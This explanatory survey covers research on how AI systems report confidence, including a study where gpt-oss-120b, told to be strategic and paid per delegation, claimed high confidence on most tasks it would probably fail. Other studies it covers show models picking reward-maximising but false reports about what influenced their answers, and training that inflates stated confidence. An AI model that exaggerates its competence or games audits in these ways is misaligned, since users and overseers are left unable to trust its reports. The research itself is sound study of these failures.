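Checking the expert's answer against new studies doesn't remove his incentive to guess. In the example, an expert who guesses "harmful" is right 60% of the time, and the regulator then concludes that he is good. If he is wrong, she learns that he didn't know, but not that he is bad, because a good expert with an unanswerable question has the same chance of guessing right and the same reason to try. Her estimate of the chance that he is good therefore falls to 50%, the same as if he had admitted his ignorance. Guessing gives him an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and admitting ignorance gives him 0.5. With other numbers, guessing is still better for him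 as long as the guess might be right and admitting ignorance would leave him no better off than a wrong guess.

For this step, Backus and Little assume that experts with identical incentives behave identically, and that the regulator reasons accordingly when she sees a wrong guess. If she instead treated every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, that still wouldn't deter guessing in the example, because guessing would be worth 0.6. It would deter guessing if 80% of experts were good, because admitting ignorance would then be worth 0.73. But she would have no good grounds for believing that a wrong guess proves incompetence, because good experts without an answer are just as tempted to guess as bad ones.

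### Checking whether the question had an answer

A good expert who lacks an answer can't predict the state of the world better than a bad one, but he knows that the question is unanswerable. The regulator can reward this knowledge if she later finds out whether the research could have settled the question. The table shows the regulator's average estimate of competence that an expert can expect, if she starts out expecting honesty and judges a failed guess as harshly as the model allows.

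| What the regulator later learns | Good expert without an answer admits it | Good expert without an answer guesses | Bad expert admits ignorance | Bad expert guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether the chemical is harmful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The good expert can now safely say "I don't know", because the check will confirm that nobody could have known, whereas it would expose him if he guessed. The bad expert risks exposure either way. Admitting ignorance exposes him when the question was answerable, which is a third of the time, and guessing exposes him the other two thirds, so he does better by admitting that he doesn't know.

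When the regulator learns only whether the question was answerable, bad experts are honest as long as g(1 − e) is at least e, or

e ≤ g/(1 + g),

which is 37.5% in the example. If she also learns whether the chemical is harmful, the limit rises to g/(g + w), where w is the probability of the likelier answer. That is 50% here. Honesty is therefore easier to sustain when most experts are good and most questions are hard.

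On its own, the answerability check gives an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful no reason to say so, since "harmless" would earn him the same reputation. It therefore gets experts to admit ignorance but yields no information about the chemical. Backus and Little show that an expert does have a reason to report what he knows if he cares even slightly about the quality of the decision, or if his answers are checked as well.

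Decisions can get worse when a larger share of questions is answerable. If that share rises from a third to 45% and the regulator checks only answerability, bad experts admit ignorance 70% of the time and guess the rest of the time, so she can no longer fully believe anyone who claims to know. On a scale where a perfect decision is worth 1, the average value of her decisions falls slightly, from 0.808 to 0.805. It would have risen to 0.825 if everyone had stayed honest.

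A regulator could ask other experts to judge whether the evidence could support an answer, much as peer reviewers judge a study's design. Someone evaluating an AI system could include some questions that nobody can answer. This works only if competent systems recognise such questions and say so. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with impossible terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 usually recognised that a task was impossible but said so much less often.

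Senders who pretend to be informed don't always harm the receiver. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, an informed sender always wants the receiver to act somewhat more boldly than the facts warrant, so it is reluctant to send a "low" message. If ignorant senders want her to act less boldly, they always say "low". She then takes that message less seriously, which makes the informed sender more willing to send it. When the informed sender's bias is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one sender in ten is ignorant, the receiver's expected squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.054. An AI system that exaggerates its confidence instead encourages the receiver to act more boldly.

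### An agent that earns a fee when people use it

A company that sells an AI agent may care more about people using it than admiring it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. In their experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.5. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.1 and the agent may fail. She should therefore delegate when the agent's chance of success is at least 0.6, which is her reliance threshold.

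The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows whether a task is easy or hard, and reports either "high" or "low" confidence. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. Honest agents report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether her agent is able or whether it is honest. A report of low confidence can make her think it is more likely to be honest but less likely to be able.

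The user finds out how the agent does on a task only if she delegates it. In Backus and Little's model, any answer can be checked, but here an agent that talks the user out of delegating a task it would probably fail also keeps that failure out of her records.

In the second round, a strategic agent has no future reputation to protect, so it always says "high" if that gets it hired. The user may still benefit from believing the report. Suppose half of agents are honest, half are able, and the two traits are independent. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and strategic agents get 25 of the hard ones. Agents report "high" on the 50 easy tasks and these 25 hard ones, and they succeed on 61.7% of the 75, just above the user's threshold.

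Reputation matters in the first round, but it can't keep strategic agents fully honest. Suppose the user believed that every agent reported honestly in that round. She would take a "high" report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then say "high", collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. Arghal and colleagues therefore find no equilibrium in which strategic agents report truthfully.

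Agents exaggerate more when their reputation would survive a failure. If the user already thinks an agent is very likely to be honest, she will keep trusting it after one failure, so it reports "high" on every hard task, no matter how much it values future fees.

A weaker reputation can survive a success but not a failure. In the example with half honest and half able agents, suppose every strategic agent says "high" in the first round. After a success, the user expects the next "high" report to be right 68% of the time, so she delegates again. After a failure, she expects 45% and stops. By bluffing on a hard task, the agent gains a fee now and has an 85% chance of losing the next one. If δ is the weight it gives to this round's fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next, it always bluffs when

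δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

that is, when δ is above 0.46.

A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. A failure would lose it too much of the user's trust if it always bluffed, and none if it never did. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that, after one particular outcome, such as a failure, the user is undecided about trusting it in the next round. In the example, this is about 65% of hard tasks. The rate depends on what the user believes about the agent. Making the agent even more patient changes how often the user gives it another chance, but not how often it bluffs.

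When an agent's reputation is so weak that even a success can't preserve it, the agent always bluffs if it values this round's fee more than the next round's. Otherwise, it bluffs only some of the time.

An agent might also understate its confidence to avoid a test that could expose it. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting requires the user to think that fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents always report easy tasks as "high" and strategic agents must outnumber them to reverse what the reports mean. In those equilibria, strategic agents report every easy task as "low" and some hard tasks as "high". This seems unlikely with a real product, because users would have to learn to treat low confidence as a sign that a task is easy.

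These results hold for a user who considers only the current round and never delegates just to test the agent. A hospital could run such tests and learn things about the agent that this user never does.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its instructions described the game, stated the fee and included the line "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY." The researchers also gave the model its true chance of success on each task, 85% or 15%, so poor self-assessment could not explain a false report. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid replies.

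The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98% of easy tasks. However, it bluffed less often than a perfect strategist would. In situations where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them.

The model also estimated its earnings from each report before choosing one. When the two estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time. But the estimates themselves were inaccurate, as in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. The model put the chance that the user would act on a "high" report at 68% in situations where she was certain to, and it overestimated the risk to its reputation when there was none. If it predicted users' behavior better, it would presumably bluff more.

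The wording of the prompt also mattered. The 56% figure comes from the version that produced the least exaggeration. With four other versions, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered multiple-choice maths questions and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, once with no mention of a game and once as the agent in the game. The table compares 1,088 pairs of replies to 478 questions.

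| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence in right answers minus mean confidence in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when stated confidence is at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but exaggeration accounts for only about a third of the increase. Stated confidence rose by less than 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 6. Arghal and colleagues could not determine why the model answered worse in the game. Shortening the game's instructions or allowing a longer reply made no clear difference.

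The loss of discrimination is more serious for a user. In the game, the model's confidence in right answers was only 14 points higher than in wrong ones, half the difference it showed when asked plainly. It also used little of the scale, and 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0. A nurse with the 75% threshold who acted on answers with at least 90% confidence would gain 0.47 per answer when the model was asked plainly, but lose 0.04 per answer in the game.

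### Why scepticism recovers so little

Users who know that agents exaggerate can discount the agents' claims. To find out how much this helps, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much the measured bluffing would harm two kinds of user over two rounds. One takes every report at face value. The other knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff and what share of agents are honest and able.

Suppose again that half of agents are honest and half are able, and that the user has a single round of 100 tasks. Delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 on average compared with doing it herself, and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. If every report were truthful, she would delegate the 50 easy tasks and gain 12.5. If strategic agents bluff on 56% of their 25 hard tasks, she also gets 14 false "high" reports. If she trusts them, she loses 6.3, about half of her gain.

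The sceptic in this example does no better than the trusting user. She knows that 14 of the 64 "high" reports are false, but not which ones. About 70% of the 64 tasks will still succeed, so her best decision is also to delegate them all.

Scepticism helps when the agents are bad enough to avoid. If only 10% are honest and 10% are able, there are 26 easy tasks and about 37 bluffs. A trusting user ends up 10.3 worse off than if she had no agent. A sceptic delegates nothing and avoids that loss, but she also gives up the 6.5 she would have gained from truthful reports.

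Averaged over all the situations in the experiment, the model's reporting deprived a trusting user of 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, so even a perfectly informed sceptic could have recovered only the other 29%, or about 20 of the 68 percentage points. The unrecoverable share was larger when users had more reason to keep using an agent, rising from 59% when they thought that one agent in ten was honest to 95% when they thought that nine in ten were.

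These calculations are for idealised users and rest partly on assumptions. Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second round, as the theory predicts, and two thirds of the trusting user's loss falls in that round. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. When they tested the model in the less able role in some of the situations, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

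A higher share of able agents would reduce the harm but not remove it. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do better with no agent unless more than 64% of them were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the possible gains. Once more than 73% are able, a sceptical user who knows how the agents bluff but underestimates how many are able earns less than the trusting user, because she turns down too many good offers.

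The calculations also assume that the user can only delegate the task or do it herself. In many real cases, she could check an answer before relying on it, which would give her new information about that answer instead of a better average for all of them. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) includes this option. It treats decision support as a repeated game in which the system sends a recommendation with a signal of its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or spends resources to verify it. Her choice depends on the feedback and payoffs that the interface attaches to each option.

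In a pilot study with 180 participants, Arghal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and scored the participants' decisions. They report that participants verified more often and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often. The system followed a fixed rule for signalling its uncertainty, so the study can't show how well checking would work against a system that adapts its signals to get past it. Checking is also limited by the time it takes. A nurse can look up a child's dose in a minute, but reviewing a repair to the prescribing software may take as long as making it.

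### Whether deployed models have this incentive

The instructions in the Confidence Game told the model to be strategic, offered it a fee when its advice was followed, and said that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. A nurse's model normally receives no such instructions or fee. The 56% figure therefore shows what one model does when it is given a motive and told that misreporting is part of the role. It doesn't estimate how often models exaggerate in ordinary use.

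A model might still work out for itself that it would gain by seeming competent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models' reports were about which parts of a question had influenced their answers, not how confident they were. A checker could test some of these claims by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed.

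Under one rule, the checker focused its tests on the parts that the model had called important. Each test carried a penalty for random error, so the model could expect the most reward for reporting that nothing had mattered. Under another rule, the choice of tests didn't depend on the report, and the model could expect the most reward for telling the truth. When the instructions listed the expected reward for each possible report, the models overwhelmingly picked the report with the highest reward under both rules. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rule. In repeated rounds with feedback, they shifted only weakly toward the reports with higher rewards.

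These results suggest that current models readily follow an incentive when someone spells it out, but are much less reliable at finding it themselves. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary use, though it may not last as models get better at strategic reasoning. It also offers little protection against a company that is paid per task, because the company could write the incentive into instructions that users never see.

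Training could also make a model exaggerate its competence without the model calculating that it would gain by doing so. If the people who rate its answers prefer those that sound sure, training will reinforce confident wording. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models flatter or manipulate users. Instruction tuning also worsened calibration in the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. That fits this explanation, but instruction tuning changes many things about a model, so the result doesn't show that a reward for seeming competent was the cause.

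A more direct test would keep the Confidence Game's instructions but pay the agent the same fee whether or not the user delegates. If the agent still exaggerated, its assigned role would be a more likely cause than the payoff. For deployed models, researchers could compare versions from before and after training on human ratings, with the same questions and with raters whose preference for confident wording is known.

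The study of audit rules also suggests choosing some tests without regard to what a model claims, a precaution that doesn't require knowing the model's motives. Zhang and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent and found that it reported 63% of factors truthfully when its own claims determined how the tests were allocated. When they spread a tenth of the tests evenly, regardless of the agent's report, the figure rose to about 98%. The user in the Confidence Game has the same problem with her records, because she sees outcomes only for the tasks she delegates. A hospital could correct this by checking a random sample of a model's answers, including those the model marked as doubtful and nobody acted on.

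## Scoring and training that reward admitting uncertainty

A hospital's random checks can catch a model that exaggerates, but the developer has more control over the cause because it chooses the tests and rewards that shape the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most current tests favour models that guess.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

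A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so answering is better for its score however small p is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

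"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. But suppose a nurse acts on every answer, gaining 1 point when it is right and losing 3 when it is wrong. The nurse would lose an average of 2.10 points per question with o4-mini and 0.46 with GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini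 20.2%, so o4-mini had led only because it was more willing to guess.

False answers begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number suggests how many never appear, much as the number of species seen once in a survey suggests how many it missed.

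Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but that would lower its accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues show that this incentive to guess exists, but not how much of models' guessing it causes.

### Making errors expensive

Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tell the model so in the question. An answer with a chance p of being right is then worth

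p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) A penalty of 3 reproduces the nurse's own payoffs, so a model that maximises its score will answer the questions she would want answered and no others. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and nothing for errors has the same effect.

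The 2026 paper tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to reduce errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
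| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, and one who charged for errors would adopt it.

Stating the penalty also changed how the models answered. With an unstated penalty of 1 and no check, they scored between 0.02 and 0.43, and each scored higher when told the rule. But they didn't adjust enough when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. Without the check, all four scored below zero at those penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Telling these models the nurse's stakes did not make their answers to obscure questions safe for her to act on.

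### Differing stakes and too much silence

Any single penalty for wrong answers suits only some users. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the nurse loses an average of 0.6 by acting on it. Someone who gains 3 from a right action and loses 1 from a wrong one would gain an average of 1.4 from the same answer, but a model trained on the nurse's penalty would withhold it. Stating the penalty in each question solves this in a test, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

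OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* is right that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining can also mean withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, which they put at the top of the usual range for factual questions, it would still lose about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

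The loss is so large partly because a 5% error rate is a strict target. A penalty of 3 is less strict, since it only makes a model withhold answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. The nurse would lose on average by acting on those answers, but she might still want to see them if she could look up the dose before giving it.

Yona and colleagues want models to hedge doubtful answers. In their proposal, "I'm uncertain" should mean that the model would probably answer differently if asked again. A model can meet this standard without knowing which of its answers are true, because its hedging only has to match how much its answers vary. If it has firmly learned a wrong drug dose and repeats it every time, it will state that dose without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

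### Why a proper scoring rule rewards candour and knowledge

A developer can also score stated confidence directly. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability reports under which reporting one's real estimate gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, is one. If a sender's real estimate is p and it states c, it expects a score of

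p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better, and only the first term depends on what the sender states. That term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the sender gets the best score by reporting its real estimate.

Some plausible scoring rules don't reward reporting confidence honestly. Suppose the penalty were the plain gap between confidence and outcome, without squaring. A system that puts its chance of being right at 60% would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if it reported 60%, but only 0.40 if it claimed 100%, so training on this rule would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

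The second term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that remains even when a sender reports its uncertainty candidly. It is 0.24 at an estimate of 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A sender with more information can move its estimates closer to 0 or 1 and improve its score without being any more candid, so a good Brier score doesn't prove candour. A sender that is right 95% of the time and always claims 100% scores 0.05, far better than the 0.24 of a sender that is right 60% of the time and says so.

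The Brier score also accounts for differing stakes. Suppose receivers' thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each receiver gains 1 − t from acting on a right answer and loses t from acting on a wrong one. When the sender states confidence c, everyone with a threshold below c acts. Their results add up to c − c²/2 if the answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. This total is minus half the Brier score, plus a fixed half point if the answer is right. Training on the Brier score therefore serves receivers across the whole range of thresholds, while a penalty of 3 serves those with the nurse's threshold.

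### How preference training can raise stated confidence

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference.

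A small preference among raters for confident answers is enough to distort a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model's reward is minus its Brier score plus a bonus of b times its stated confidence. If it estimates a probability p that its answer is right, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting p + b/2, up to a limit of 100%. With b = 0.2, it reports 70% when its real estimate is 60%, and 100% when its real estimate is 90% or more. Its stated confidence still ranks answers with estimates below 90% correctly but no longer distinguishes those at 90% or above. If raters preferred confidence and nothing counteracted that preference, the model would report 100% every time.

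The most direct evidence is a finding by Leng and colleagues, described in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), that standard reward models favour answers with high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, but neither helped much when *Rewarding Doubt* compared them on trivia questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary assistant asked for its confidence.

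Human raters are one possible cause, and rewards for correctness are another. Reasoning models often learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no person judging the style. This reward favours guessing, just as the tests do.

### Rewarding right answers and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from that reward. A model that gives an answer with confidence c earns

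z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When c equals the real chance p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance.

The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and score perfectly. The logarithmic rule, which gives ln c for a right answer at confidence c and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score in this reward, an honest answer at 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the answer first and using the logarithmic rule to reward only the confidence that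 follows. They report substantially better calibration, including on tasks not used in training.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other tests, including trivia, maths and science.

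| Reward in training | Right | AUROC | ECE | Right, other tests | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A model rewarded only for right answers scored as if it claimed 100% confidence every time, since its expected calibration error (ECE) equalled its error rate and its AUROC was at chance, meaning its confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy and made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, the model kept almost all of the improvement in separating right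 from wrong answers, but only part of the improvement in ECE, which at 0.21 is still too high to take its stated confidence at face value.

The trained model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the model trained only on right answers to do the same lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

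### When only the level of confidence improves

The same reward worked less well on a newer model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied it to Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

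They trace the problem to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more than average, so it learns little about figures it seldom tries. If it states a figure with probability π, and that figure earns u on average while its reports as a whole earn J, the push towards the figure is

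π(u − J).

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and considers only two confidence figures, "95%" and "40%". If it says "40%" in 2% of its attempts, training pushes it towards that better figure about 13 times more weakly than if it said each figure half the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model studies examples with a wide range of confidence figures. They let the model attempt each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of attempts that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 attempts succeed, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which average 60% over the 50 attempts. The model sees equal numbers of examples for each target, and it learns to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.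 Across 16 tests and five training methods, the extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed similar. The training was in maths, and the tests included both maths and general reasoning.

A lack of low-confidence examples also undermined a preregistered experiment. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched its number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching falsehoods, the plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the low-confidence targets. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

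In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli kept all the questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia and from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so most of the gain was on the kind of question used in training. The model had learned to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones more often, but its stated confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when its confidence was 5% and 77.1% of the time when it was 95%. Its accuracy on trivia was still more than seven points lower than before training. The training signal required an answer key to count right answers, so it was more than the self-consistency named in the paper's title.

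### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They made many copies of the model with small random changes, scored each copy, and adjusted the original towards the copies that did best. A copy got 2 points for saying "yes" and answering correctly, 0 for saying "yes" and answering incorrectly, and 1 whenever it said "no". If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, saying "yes" gets 2p points on average and saying "no" gets 1, so the model should say "yes" when p is above 50%.

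Park and colleagues measured discrimination by d′, which compares how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right and to those it gets wrong. A d′ of zero means its "yes" carries no information. In five small open models, d′ rose from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, about the level of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). They report that the gains extended to other datasets, other languages and invented facts they had taught the model beforehand. The invented facts are a useful test because the model had never practised judging whether it knew them.

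These models are similarly good at telling which questions they can answer, but they aren't equally useful. After training, Qwen2.5-3B was right 70% of the time when it said it knew the answer, which is below the nurse's threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 96% of the time, because it knew far more of the answers. It also underestimated its knowledge, getting 82% right of the questions it said it didn't know.

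Agents can learn from the results of whole tasks. Hathidara scored the confidence an agent stated at each step by whether the task eventually succeeded. Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in simulated household chores and from 0.46 to 0.85 in online shopping. The higher figures fell to 0.63 and 0.81 after adjustment for step number and output length, which can inflate AUROC.

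On live household tasks, training reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12, while AUROC over the first three steps rose by only between 0.05 and 0.10. Confidence scores therefore moved closer to actual success rates, but improved less at separating successes from failures. The experiments on recorded attempts trained a separate version for each environment, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar work.

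For shopping, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to show which was best. One of them, the unsquared gap, encourages models to exaggerate their confidence. AUROC doesn't measure exaggeration, so a developer who relied on it might choose a reward that produces confidence figures that can't be taken at face value.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how their models should handle uncertainty. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI, in the December 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

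Ranking right answers above no answer, and no answer above errors, doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, any penalty for errors fits this ranking. With a penalty of 0.01, the model should answer even when it is only 1% sure, while with a penalty of 99 it should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

Measured behaviour can still conflict with the ranking. GPT-5 scored below zero on SimpleQA with a stated penalty of 3, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing. But GPT-5 came out before the December 2025 version, so its score is a poor test of whether the document works. Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model, still guesses more often than not on benchmark questions it can't answer correctly. That alone doesn't show that it falls short of its constitution, because a model can say that it is guessing, and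 a benchmark that records only whether an answer was right, wrong or missing doesn't separate those guesses from confident ones.

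## How people respond to stated confidence

A model that has learned to flag its guesses helps the nurse only if she acts differently when she sees the flag. According to theories of communication, she should believe confident statements more than doubtful ones, since otherwise expressing doubt has no effect. She should also trust a source less once its confidence has proved wrong, or it can exaggerate without penalty. Psychologists tested both expectations with human witnesses and advisers before anyone tested them with language models.

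### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made the error, but less credible when both did. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that an unsure witness who made the error was as likely to prompt a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

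Only about a dozen students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 participants showed the same pattern. Those participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. Using that evidence takes attention. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. The first was confident both times, and the second only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness, but five- and six-year-olds believed the first, as did adults under extra mental load. A nurse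 on a busy shift may respond more like the adults under load.

### Advisers whose mistakes are hard to see

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) measured both how people used advice and what they thought of the adviser. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. After making a first estimate, each participant saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Participants believed the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

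Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. They rated the confident adviser higher than the unconfident one when both were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but lower when both were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

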